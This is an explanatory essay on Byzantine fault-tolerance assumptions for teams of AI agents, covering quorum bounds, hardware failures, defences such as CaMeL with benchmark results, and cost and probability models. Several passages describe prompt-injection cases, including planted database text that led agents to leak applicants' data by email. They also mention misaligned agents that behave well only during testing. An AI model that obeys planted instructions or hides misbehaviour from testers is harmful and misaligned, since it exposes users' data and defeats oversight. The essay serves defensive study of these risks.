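# Are worst-case Byzantine assumptions too pessimistic for learned AI agents?

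## What the Byzantine assumption says about a group of agents

Distributed computing is the study of separate computers that exchange messages and have to work as one system. Much of the field is about failure. A bank or an aircraft, for example, runs several computers side by side so that the service continues when one of them breaks. Before designers can prove that it will continue, they have to state a *fault model*, which specifies how components may fail, how many may fail, and how the network between them behaves. The harshest fault model in wide use is the Byzantine one, which allows up to a fixed number of components to do anything at all, including lie and conspire, and requires the others to succeed anyway.

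Researchers have recently proposed the same model for teams of *learned agents*, systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than from programmed rules. Whether it suits them is disputed. Suppose that four language-model agents (programs in which a language model reads, decides and acts through software tools) look after a payments service, and that each controls one of its four servers. When someone proposes a change to the live system, each agent reads it, tests it and sends the other three its vote, "apply" or "reject". Each agent counts the votes itself, without a person or central program to do it, and acts on an outcome once it has enough votes for it.

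### How an agent can fail

An agent with a *crash fault* stops and sends nothing more. An agent with an *omission fault* keeps running properly but fails to send some of its messages. An agent with a *timing fault* sends the right message too early or too late. A *Byzantine fault* is arbitrary behaviour. The agent may vote for a change that failed its own tests, misreport another agent's vote, send nothing for an hour, or tell agent A "apply" and agent B "reject". Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called *equivocation*, and it causes most of the difficulty with Byzantine faults.

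*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) ranks crash, omission and Byzantine faults as increasingly destructive. A Byzantine agent can stop, or drop and delay its messages, so a design that tolerates Byzantine faults also tolerates crash and omission faults.

To survive, the group needs both safety and liveness. *Safety* means that the group never decides anything wrong or contradictory. In the example, no two correct agents may act on opposite decisions, since that would leave the servers with different settings. This meaning is much narrower than in "AI safety". *Liveness* means that the group eventually reaches a decision. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since agents that never act are safe and agents that act on the first vote to arrive never get stuck. To achieve both, designers set a *quorum*, the number of matching votes the group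 requires before it acts.

### Why one Byzantine agent takes a group of four

Call the size of the group n, the largest number of faulty members f, and the quorum q. Liveness puts a ceiling on q. Up to f agents may never answer, and an agent that is waiting for votes cannot tell a dead colleague from a slow one. It has to be able to act on the votes of the other n − f, so

q ≤ n − f.

Safety puts a floor under q. Suppose that one correct agent sees a quorum for "apply" while another sees a quorum for "reject". Any two sets of q members, drawn from a group of n, have at least 2q − n members in common, and every common member must have voted both ways. Only a faulty agent does that. If the overlap always contains more than f members, at least one of them is correct, and the two quorums cannot both exist. So

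2q − n ≥ f + 1.

Putting the largest permitted quorum, n − f, into the second line gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

With four agents and one possible fault, the quorum is three. Any two sets of three agents share at least two members, and at most one of those is faulty. Agent D might equivocate, sending "apply" to A and B and "reject" to C. If A and B favour the change and C opposes it, "apply" gets three votes (A, B and D) and "reject" gets at most two (C and D).

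Three agents are too few to tolerate one faulty agent. The quorum can be at most two, because if all three had to vote, the faulty agent could block every decision by staying silent. But two quorums of two may share only one member. Suppose that member, C, is faulty and tells A "apply" and B "reject". If A favours the change and B opposes it, each counts two votes for its own side, so A changes its server and B does not.

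A crashed agent, unlike a Byzantine one, cannot vote both ways, so an overlap of one member is enough. The same algebra then gives n ≥ 2f + 1. Tolerating one crash therefore takes three agents, compared with four for one Byzantine fault.

Four correct agents could split two against two and stall, so a protocol needs more than a single count of votes. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) handles this by making one machine the leader. The leader makes a proposal, the others confirm to each other that they all received the same one, and they act after another round of confirmations. If the leader appears to have failed, another machine takes over. The quorum in these rounds is 2f + 1, or three out of four in the smallest group.

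The bound dates back to Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980). *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* proved that 3f + 1 processors are enough and that, with unsigned messages, no protocol can manage with fewer. The proof that 3f + 1 are enough already relies on overlap, since two sets that each hold more than (n + f)/2 members must share more than f. To prove that fewer are not enough, the paper starts with three processors, one of which lies. The liar can send each honest processor a story that fits the facts that processor has, so neither can tell whether the liar or the other honest processor is lying. Any larger group of up to 3f members can be divided into three blocks of at most f, and the same argument applies to the blocks. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about generals who besiege a city, communicate by messenger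 and have traitors among them.

The number 3f + 1 depends on conditions that a team of AI agents may not meet. One is that the group has no trusted party. If the four agents sent their votes to a program that the operators trust, each agent would have only one vote on record, so equivocation would achieve nothing. If the correct agents all vote alike, the program could then wait for f + 1 matching votes, and a group of 2f + 1 would be enough.

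The other condition concerns the network. If messages arrive within a known time and carry signatures that nobody can forge, agents can catch one that signs two contradictory votes by comparing the messages they received. In that setting Pease and colleagues reach agreement with any number of faulty processors. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives 2f + 1 processors as sufficient in general, which is also the number needed for the correct members to hold a majority. Dwork and colleagues proved that when delays are uncertain, tolerating f Byzantine faults requires more than 3f processors with or without signatures, compared with more than 2f for crashes and omissions. An agent cannot keep waiting for evidence that another agent lied, because the agent holding that evidence may have crashed. Delays on the internet are normally uncertain, so most practical designs accept 3f + 1. Castro and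 Liskov's protocol stays safe however late messages arrive, and only its liveness depends on delays not growing without limit.

### Byzantine faults without an enemy

The Byzantine generals problem came out of aircraft control, although its talk of generals and traitors suggests sabotage. Lamport credits its first formulation to engineers working on SIFT, an early flight-control computer, and NASA helped fund both papers. The 1982 paper treats "random malfunction" and "malicious intelligence" as separate cases but applies the same algorithms to both. The two cases differ only in how strong the signatures have to be.

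Such faults have since occurred in real hardware. On 13 May 2008, while a Space Shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124, one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second one also disagreed, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, the remaining two disagreed with each other as well. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces these disagreements to a cracked diode in a unit that relays data to the computers, all of which were healthy. The crack shortened some of the electrical pulses on the data line, and whether a computer registered a shortened pulse depended on how sensitive its receiver was. The broken part had therefore equivocated, giving different computers different data. NASA judged that four computers were enough to tolerate one such fault, but the software meant to handle it was wrongly designed.

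A timing fault can have the same effect. NASA also describes tests in which researchers exposed the controller chips of a vehicle data network to heavy ions. Some damaged chips began to transmit slightly early. Receivers with slightly fast clocks accepted those messages, receivers with slower clocks rejected them, and the network split into two groups that could no longer communicate with each other.

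Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) collected observations of this sort in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* because they thought that builders of highly dependable systems still misunderstood the problem. One set of incidents, in the digital controls of a commercial airliner, almost caused the whole aircraft type to be grounded, according to a synopsis by RVS, a German group that studies computer system safety. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes a more recent incident to the same cause. All three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei in June 2020, and the aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway.

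Byzantine faults also occur in ordinary data centres. Most system software treats a processor as *fail-stop*, which Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defines as halting before any error becomes visible to others. Hochschild, Turner, Mogul and colleagues at Google call this a fiction in *Cores that don't count* (2021). They report "mercurial" cores, calculating units inside a processor that passed the factory's tests but occasionally return a wrong result with no other symptom. Facebook's engineers found hundreds of processors with such defects. Their paper, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), gives the example of a chip that under certain conditions multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5, with nothing in the error log. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which presents a method for testing processors, explains that such errors can be worse than a crash because server software generally tolerates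 crashes but not corruption that nobody observes. *ITHICA* (2026) offers a further way to check instructions for these errors.

These cases are good evidence that a component can behave in ways its designers never listed, even when no one is directing it. They are weaker evidence for the harsher Byzantine assumptions, that a faulty component may deliberately work against the system or send different values to different recipients. The diode had no aim, and a core that wrongly computes 5 may well send the same 5 to every recipient, which a simple majority would outvote.

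### From processors to AI modules

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, carry the model over to AI almost unchanged. They treat an AI module that is unreliable, corrupted or malicious as the equivalent of a Byzantine node. To tolerate f such modules they propose running 3f + 1 in parallel on the same input and letting a consensus protocol choose the output. For one fault that means four modules, three of which must agree before the system acts. They reject the protocols that allow only for crashes, on the ground that an AI module might produce actively misleading output. The modules should run in isolation from one another, so that a bad one can influence the result only through its vote. They should also differ in architecture, training data, hardware and, ideally, vendor.

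The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments. It cites the Space Shuttle's four voting computers as proof that the approach works in practice. But those computers split four ways during a 2008 countdown, which shows that enough copies do not help if the protocol between them is wrong. The paper also sets one quorum too low, letting an action go ahead after "at least 3 (or 4)" approvals when there are five modules and one possible fault. Two sets of three may share only one member, and that member may be the faulty one, so the smallest safe quorum is four if modules can equivocate. With n modules and up to f faults, the familiar quorum of 2f + 1 is right only when n = 3f + 1. Larger groups need a quorum greater than (n + f)/2.

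The move to AI also changes what "faulty" means. For Lamport and colleagues, a loyal general is one who follows the algorithm, and everyone knows what the algorithm prescribes. No written rule gives the right answer to an open question. One of deVadoss and Artzt's examples uses disagreement with the majority as a proxy for error. Several instances of a language model answer the same user, and the system flags an instance as potentially faulty when its answer contains dubious material that the other answers don't.

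deVadoss and Artzt state the limits of their proposal plainly. Tolerating a single fault takes up to four times the computation. The guarantee is void if one flaw can affect more than f modules at once, and modules that share a flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

### Five claims in one assumption

"Assume f Byzantine faults" sounds like a single premise. It contains five claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another. Three are pessimistic:

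- Faulty members may do anything. In the words of the 1982 paper, traitors "may do anything they wish". The usual exceptions are that they cannot forge a correct member's signature or delay its messages for ever.
- Faulty members act in concert. Castro and Liskov allow for an adversary who coordinates the faulty machines and slows down the correct ones so as to do the most damage. A University of Washington lecture on their protocol adds that the attacker knows exactly what protocol the other machines are running.
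- Nothing is known about how likely any of this is. The model contains a maximum number of faults and no probabilities. A combination of lies that would come up by chance once in a thousand years counts for as much as one that comes up every week.

The other two are optimistic, and discussions of how gloomy the model is tend to pass over them:

- At most f members are faulty. If two of the four agents in the example are Byzantine, they can complete a quorum of three for "apply" with A and another for "reject" with B, and the proof offers no protection at all.
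- All the other members are correct. They follow the protocol exactly and, given the same input, produce the same output. Castro and Liskov require their machines to be deterministic for this reason. With learned agents the claim is far from automatic, since copies of one model may share a mistake.

Castro and Liskov also assume that machines become faulty independently, which is consistent with faulty machines acting in concert afterwards. An attacker who has broken into two servers can make them work together, but breaking into the first should not have made the second easier to break into. To keep failures independent, Castro and Liskov recommend that each machine run a different implementation of the software and a different operating system, under a different administrator with a different password. The bound f is only as believable as those precautions. For a team of agents built on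 one language model, the counterpart of using different implementations would be to run each agent on a different model.

A designer can accept some of the five claims without accepting the others. For example, they can keep a maximum number of faults without assuming that the faulty agents conspire, or set separate bounds for hostile agents and for agents that merely err.

### The two sides of the dispute

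Both sides can draw on the last paragraph of the 1982 paper, where Lamport and colleagues concede that protection against arbitrary malfunction inherently seems to take a lot of resources, and that the only way to reduce them is to assume something about the type of failure. Those who think the Byzantine assumption is too pessimistic for learned agents argue that most failures of a language model are ordinary mistakes that nobody is coordinating. Developers can run an agent on thousands of test cases and measure how often it goes wrong, which designers in the 1980s could seldom do for a rare hardware fault. On this view, designers who ignore those measurements spend money and time on extra agents and extra rounds of messages to defeat a conspiracy that does not exist, when they could use the same resources to build better agents or better checks.

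Defenders of the assumption point to cases where something like an adversary does direct an agent's behavior. An outsider can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads. A misaligned agent, which pursues goals its operators did not intend, might behave well throughout testing. In either case, an error rate measured on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves during an attack or after testing ends, and copies of one model may all respond to the same trigger. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a single compromised agent can spread malicious intent through its peers' trust until the whole network is compromised. For systems in which one wrong action could be very harmful, defenders can quote the 1982 paper on convenient assumptions about failure: "when extremely high reliability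 is required, such assumptions cannot be made".

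## What it costs to design for the worst case

Designing for the worst case makes AI agents less useful, because agents that work under its restrictions leave more of their tasks unfinished. This is a more serious drawback than the extra agents, which critics who call the design wasteful usually cite. Tolerating f faulty agents can take 3f + 1 agents in total, so guarding against one faulty agent can mean using four for a job that one could do. On an ordinary day, the other three seem to add only expense. But many teams of AI agents can get by with fewer than 3f + 1, and the messages between them cost little.

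### How many agents it takes

The number depends on how agents may fail, how the network behaves and whether the group has a vote counter it can trust.

| Conditions | Agents needed | For one fault | For two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only, messages arrive within a known time | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Crashes only, uncertain delays | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Byzantine faults, a trusted program counts the votes | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
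| Byzantine faults, no trusted party, known delays, signed messages | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Byzantine faults, no trusted party, uncertain delays | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

The row with the trusted program matters most for AI, because a company that deploys a team of agents often runs the whole team itself. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) write in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that one such design, in which a central agent delegates subtasks to specialised ones, is increasingly common. If the payments company adds a trusted vote counter, and the servers obey only this program, three agents are enough to tolerate one liar. The liar can neither push through a change that both correct agents reject nor block one that both support.

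*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses majority voting of this kind in a product for businesses but explains the saving differently. It treats a model's wrong answers as crash faults, and credits this relaxation for needing only 2f + 1 agents where Byzantine protocols need 3f + 1. But a crashed agent sends nothing, while a wrong answer is a vote for the wrong outcome. The saving comes from counting the votes centrally, and it would remain if f of the voters lied on purpose. So a company that runs its agents centrally can avoid needing 3f + 1 of them without assuming that they are honest.

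If only safety matters, f + 1 agents are enough. The program can require all of them to approve a change, and since at least one is correct, no change goes ahead without a correct agent's approval. However, this rule sacrifices liveness, because one faulty agent can block every change.

The counter has to be ordinary software, because a language model that summarizes the other agents' reports is open to the same attacks as they are. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a team of three agents to send a summary to a colleague. The central agent included the planted text in its request, and the agent that handled messages also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. An attacker can't pass instructions this way through a program that accepts only "apply" or "reject".

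A single trusted counter can also crash or be taken over by an intruder, and then the group stops or obeys the intruder. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes a way to spread that risk without running the full application on every machine. One group of 3f + 1 machines, of which f may be faulty, runs a small generic library that only agrees on the order of requests. A second group of 2g + 1 machines, of which g may be faulty, runs the application and carries out the requests. To tolerate one fault in each group, the payments team would need four small programs to handle the agreement and three language-model agents to judge the changes. Model calls would then cost three times as much as with a single agent, even without a single trusted counter.

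*Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) points out that standard replication also needs deterministic applications. Language models normally are not deterministic. If the two correct agents in a group of three disagree about a change, the lying agent decides the vote. A partial remedy is to have one agent draft the change while the others only approve or reject it, so they don't have to produce identical text. Castro and Liskov handled file time stamps similarly. Their leader proposed a time, and the other machines applied a fixed rule to it instead of each reading its own clock. But correct agents can still disagree about whether a draft is good, and adding voters reduces that problem without removing it.

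### Messages, delays and repeated judgments

Without a trusted counter, the members have to compare notes with one another. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the leader sends its proposal to the n − 1 others. Each of them sends a confirmation to everyone else, and then all n members send a second one. The total for one decision is

(n − 1) + (n − 1)² + n(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1).

When agents send their votes directly to one another, each decision takes 24 messages for four agents, 84 for seven and 1,860 for the 31 agents needed to tolerate ten faults. A trusted counter sends each agent the proposal and gets one vote back, so tolerating ten faults takes 21 agents and 42 messages. Some later protocols, such as HotStuff (2019), also avoid the quadratic growth by sending votes through the leader.

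Castro and Liskov measured how much time the extra messages add. An empty request, which only runs the protocol, took 3.35 milliseconds, 309% more than the 0.82 milliseconds it took on a single machine. But on a benchmark that imitates a programmer working with files, their replicated system was only 3% slower than a standard commercial system. The 3% figure slightly understates the slowdown, because their system relied on its copies to keep data safe and did not have to write each change to disk before replying. Still, the added time should also be a small share of the total for AI agents. A language model may take several seconds to judge a proposed change, so a few more milliseconds would hardly matter, and even the longer delays of the internet would usually be small by comparison.

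This is only true if ordinary software sends the confirmations. If the agents negotiate in prose, a model has to read and write every message, and it may also get the protocol wrong. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tests agents that work this way and finds that just mentioning possible traitors in their prompts makes them agree less often. Faulty leaders can also delay agreement. In the leader-based systems that *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) criticises, each round considers only one leader's proposal, so each bad leader can waste a round. If a round takes twenty seconds of model time, two bad leaders in a row add forty seconds.

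The judgments use the most computing. Patel and colleagues ran each small step of a task between five and thirteen times. The delay grew by only 47% because the runs were parallel, and the reported cost fell by 80% because the models were lightweight. Those figures come from the company that makes the system, and its reliability estimates assume that models err independently. Still, the figures show that the cost of replication depends heavily on what a designer replicates, since five small models may cost less than one large one.

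### Tasks that protected agents leave unfinished

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, designs for the worst case without replication. It protects a single agent and assumes that any outside text may hijack the model that reads it. It splits the agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. The second reads the emails, web pages and files, but it has no tools and can only supply values, such as a date or an address. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block an action that breaks a security policy, such as sending private data to a stranger. An attacker who fully controls the second model can corrupt values, and so influence which of the program's branches the agent takes, but cannot add a step.

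The original test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains planted attacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, while the undefended agent solved 84%. That drop of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that does not depend on recognising the attack.

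Later measurements are less favourable. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and ran them with and without CaMeL on each agent.

| Model | Harmless tasks done, unprotected | Harmless tasks done, with CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, unprotected | Attacks that succeed, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
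| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The top row is a strong example for critics, because GPT-5.5 lost 13 points of usefulness and gained no measurable security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking the zero to mean that the model is immune. Their benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks found some that worked against every leading model tested. The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. An extended version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and outside data apart during handovers stopped those too, but it lowered GPT-5.5's usefulness score further, to 66.0%.

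On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, the same researchers found that CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 82.1%, a difference that could be due to chance with 112 tasks. Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%. The average loss was 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 across the two strongest, so stronger models seem to lose less under the restrictions, though not reliably. Most failures occurred because the first model must write its program before any of the data has been read. An ordinary agent that finds an empty folder can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains that branch.

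These tests left CaMeL's optional security policies switched off. Switching them on can greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks. It completed 67% to 71% of them without policies, depending on the model, and 37.5% with policies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. Planning in advance is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, built a CaMeL design for these agents that kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks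 that a given run never used.

The criticism that worst-case design is wasteful is partly right, but the loss varies with the design. Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which tests its program in a simulated environment before running it on real data. The program can also mark specific outside data in advance as trusted for a specific purpose. With its policies enforced, Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL completed without policies. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs, both on a task where the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. No rule about where data comes from can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in that file. At least part of the earlier loss therefore came from how CaMeL was engineered, not from the worst-case assumption behind it.

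### A precedent from federated learning

Critics can point to federated learning, where researchers assumed stronger attackers than the evidence supported. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending in updates computed from their own data. A compromised device can poison the model with harmful updates, so researchers developed Byzantine-robust methods for combining the devices' updates. Much of this research assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the devices, which is hard to achieve when the devices are millions of phones.

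In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) re-examined untargeted attacks, which try to make the model worse in general, under conditions closer to those of real deployments. They concluded that federated learning was highly robust in practice even with simple, low-overhead defences. The more elaborate worst-case methods were therefore addressing a problem that was mostly absent in this setting.

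*SoK* (2025), a later benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, gives reason for caution about generalising the 2022 conclusion. It objects that researchers had typically tested defences in isolation and against a limited range of attacks. A lightweight defence that did well in such tests may still fail against other attacks. The 2022 conclusion also doesn't cover targeted attacks, which plant a hidden behaviour and leave general performance intact.

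The precedent applies poorly to small teams. The earlier assumption was too pessimistic because there were so many participants, and most agent teams have only a handful. An attacker who takes over one phone among ten million controls a negligible share of the updates, but one who hijacks one of four agents has a quarter of the votes, which is the most that a Byzantine protocol for four agents can tolerate.

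### Ways to pay less

Defenders of worst-case design reply that a system can prepare for the worst case without always using the slow methods it requires. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, for example, machines use slow digital signatures only when they replace a leader, and otherwise rely on authentication codes that they can compute about a thousand times faster. They also carry out a request tentatively before the last round of confirmations, which cuts the message delays from five to four, and undo it if a change of leader cancels the request.

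A fast path saves more when the judgments are the main expense. Two agents could review each change to the payments service, with a trusted program counting their votes. If they agree, the program has the f + 1 matching votes it needs to tolerate one faulty agent (f = 1), and it acts. If they disagree or one doesn't respond, it calls a third. If this happens on 5% of changes, each change takes an average of 2.05 judgments. A faulty agent can force the third call every time by voting against the other, but this leaves a record of lost votes that operators can investigate. Some data-centre designs similarly keep spare copies idle until the active ones give different results.

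Trusted hardware can also reduce the number of agents needed. A small tamper-resistant chip can number every message a machine sends and never reuse a number. The machine then can't sign "apply" for A and "reject" for B under the same number, which rules out undetected equivocation and brings the group back to 2f + 1 agents without a central counter. But the chip doesn't affect what an agent believes, so a hijacked agent that sends the same bad vote to everyone still passes the check.

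The cheapest option is often to protect only the actions that matter most. Suppose the payments team makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 20 are irreversible. At $1.50 per decision, protecting all of them costs $1,500 a day, while protecting only the 20 costs $30. The other 980 can use fast paths that rely on undoing mistakes. Deciding which actions to protect is difficult, because a harmless-looking step, such as reading a file, can prepare an irreversible one, such as sending its contents to a stranger.

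Experiments suggest that narrower protection preserves usefulness. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of rules on AgentDojo, each added to the benchmark's built-in defence. With the built-in defence alone, agents completed 83.7% of harmless tasks. Tracking all information reduced this to 33.2%, while rules about individual actions and their arguments reduced it to 62.5%. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules, did better still in its developers' tests. Singh and Srinivasa report that it reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. In *SecureClaw*'s adapted run, however, Progent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks and let 24 of 629 attacks through.

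### When protection pays for itself

A short calculation shows how these costs compare with the losses they prevent. Let p be the probability that someone attacks a given decision, and L the loss if the attack succeeds. Protection costs C per decision and lowers an attack's chance of success by D. It prevents an average loss of p × D × L, so it pays when

p > C / (D × L).

Suppose each agent's judgment costs $0.50 and the company uses four agents where it could have used one. The three extra judgments make C = $1.50. With D = 0.9 and L = $100,000, protection pays if p is greater than 1.50 / 90,000, or 1 in 60,000. At 1,000 decisions a day, that is one attack every two months. If an attack could cost at most $10, protection would pay only if more than one decision in six were under attack.

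A value of 0.9 for D may be too high. It means that nearly every attack succeeds without protection and almost none with it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, CaMeL achieved a reduction of 0.356 for GPT-4.1 and 0.015 for Fable 5. With the same C and L, the threshold would be about 1 in 24,000 for GPT-4.1 and 1 in 1,000 for Fable 5. Protection is worth less for a model that already resists most attacks, unless attackers adapt and start to succeed more often.

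C should include lost usefulness as well as computation. If a finished maintenance task is worth $20, Fable 5's drop from 88.4% to 67.0% costs $4.28 per task before any extra model calls. Even if CaMeL achieved a D of 0.9, this cost alone would put the threshold for a $100,000 loss at about 1 in 21,000. Restrictions that stop an agent from finishing such tasks can cost more than running three additional agents.

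Developers can measure C, and they can estimate L and, less reliably, D. The dispute is mostly about p. Critics would estimate p from past incidents, and for many everyday tasks they could reasonably put it below the threshold. Defenders answer that an attacker chooses when to strike and has most reason to do so where a decision is valuable and unprotected, so a period with few incidents may be a poor guide to the next month. The Byzantine assumption avoids this dispute by leaving out p, but without p developers cannot tell whether the protection is worth C.

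## Failure probabilities in place of a fixed number of faults

Worst-case design leaves out the probability that more than f members will fail, as well as the probability of an attack. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that this omission makes its guarantees look stronger than they are. Any machine can fail, so there is always some chance that f + 1 of them will fail together, in which case the proof no longer applies. A protocol that is correct "with up to one fault" is therefore correct only with a certain probability, which designers could calculate and publish. Storage companies already advertise their services this way, in "nines" such as 99.9%.

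They propose a *probabilistic fault model*, which gives each machine a probability of failing instead of assuming a fixed maximum number of faults. Designers use those probabilities and an acceptable level of risk to work out how many machines they need.

### Fault curves

Frank and colleagues use the term *fault curve* for how a machine's probability of failing changes over time. Disks, for example, fail often when new, rarely in the middle of their lives, and often again as they wear out. Servers fail more often around software updates and sudden changes in workload. Operators of large data centres record such failures in detail, so they can estimate the curves.

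The curves also distinguish kinds of fault that the Byzantine model treats alike. About 4% of servers suffer an ordinary failure in a year, while the silent miscalculations that Google traced to defective cores affect roughly 0.01%. A designer who assumes only crashes ignores these miscalculations, but assuming Byzantine faults adds the overhead of guarding against them all the time.

Frank and colleagues would extend the curves to hostile behaviour. Large organisations already estimate how likely an attacker is to compromise a machine, and a group whose members have different owners could assign a higher probability to members whose owner it distrusts. These estimates are less certain than disk statistics because they depend partly on judgments about what other people will do.

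For a learned agent, the counterpart of a fault curve would be its probability of a wrong judgment for each model version and type of task. Developers would have to measure these probabilities again after replacing the model, as they would after a software update.

### The odds behind a quorum

Frank and colleagues calculate how often a protocol fails by listing every combination of working and failed machines, checking which combinations the protocol survives, and adding up their probabilities. They do this for Castro and Liskov's protocol (PBFT) and for Raft, a popular protocol that tolerates only crashes.

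Both protocols use several quorums. Let S be the number of machines that must save a decision before it counts, and V the number that must take part in installing a new leader. Raft is safe if

n < S + V and n < 2V.

The first condition ensures that at least one machine involved in installing a new leader knows about every earlier decision. The second prevents two leaders from winning at once. Raft is live if enough machines are still working to fill both quorums.

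PBFT also needs a quorum of E machines to confirm that the leader sent everyone the same proposal. If B machines are Byzantine, it is safe when

B < 2E − n and B < S + V − n.

This is the overlap argument behind the 3f + 1 bound, but it uses the actual number of Byzantine machines instead of the assumed maximum. Liveness requires enough correct machines to form every quorum by themselves, and too few Byzantine machines to force a change of leader on their own.

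Suppose that each machine fails with probability 1%, independently of the others. Three Raft machines stop making progress when two or three of them fail, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Four PBFT machines tolerate one fault, and the probability of two or more is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006.

The same method gives the other rows of this table.

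| Group | Each machine fails | Safety lost | Liveness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raft, 3 machines | 1% | never | 0.030% |
| Raft, 9 machines | 8% | never | 0.031% |
| PBFT, 4 machines | 1% | 0.059% | 0.059% |
| PBFT, 5 machines | 1% | 0.001% | 0.098% |
| PBFT, 7 machines | 1% | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Frank and colleagues summarise the first row by calling Raft "only 99.97% safe and live". By their conditions for safety and liveness, the remaining 0.03% is entirely the probability of losing liveness, because Raft's safety depends on its quorum sizes, which crashes do not change.

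A group of nine machines that each fail 8% of the time is as reliable as a group of three that each fail 1% of the time. If each of the less reliable machines costs a tenth as much, the group of nine costs 30% as much as the group of three.

In the PBFT rows, a group of five machines is safer than a group of four, although both tolerate one fault under the fixed bound. The group of five uses quorums of four, which overlap in at least three members, so two Byzantine members are no longer enough to make the group contradict itself. Frank and colleagues estimate that the fifth machine improves safety by a factor of 42 to 60 but raises the risk of getting stuck by a factor of about 1.7. Five machines are also safer than seven, because a group of seven has more members that can fail and its quorums overlap no more than those of a group of five.

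Fault curves also help a group make better use of its most reliable members. In the paper's example, seven Raft machines that each fail 8% of the time are 99.88% reliable. Replacing three of them with machines that fail 1% of the time raises this only to 99.98%, because Raft does not distinguish between the machines and may save a decision only on the less reliable ones. Requiring every quorum to include at least one of the more reliable machines raises data durability to 99.994%.

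### The same arithmetic for agents

The calculation applies directly to agents whose votes go to a trusted program. If each of three agents misjudges a change 8% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 1.8% of cases. At 1,000 decisions a day, that is about 18 wrong decisions, compared with 80 for a single agent.

The time period matters more for agents than for hardware, because a server's failure rate is usually given per year and an agent's error rate per judgment. A risk of 0.0003 a year is negligible for most purposes, but the same risk on each of 1,000 daily decisions produces a failure every three or four days on average.

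Suppose the payments company wants fewer than one wrong decision in ten years on its 20 irreversible actions a day. That is 73,000 decisions, so the risk on each must stay below about 1 in 73,000. If the agents err independently 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about once in 3,400 decisions, or 22 times in the decade. A majority of five is wrong about once in 100,000, which meets the target. The company therefore chooses a group that tolerates two faults because of its target and the agents' error rate, without having to assume f = 2.

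The program could also guard more strongly against approving bad changes than against rejecting good ones. If it requires four of the five agents to approve a change, a bad change passes only when four of them err together, about once in 20 million cases, but one good change in a thousand is rejected. That is probably worthwhile when the change can't be undone.

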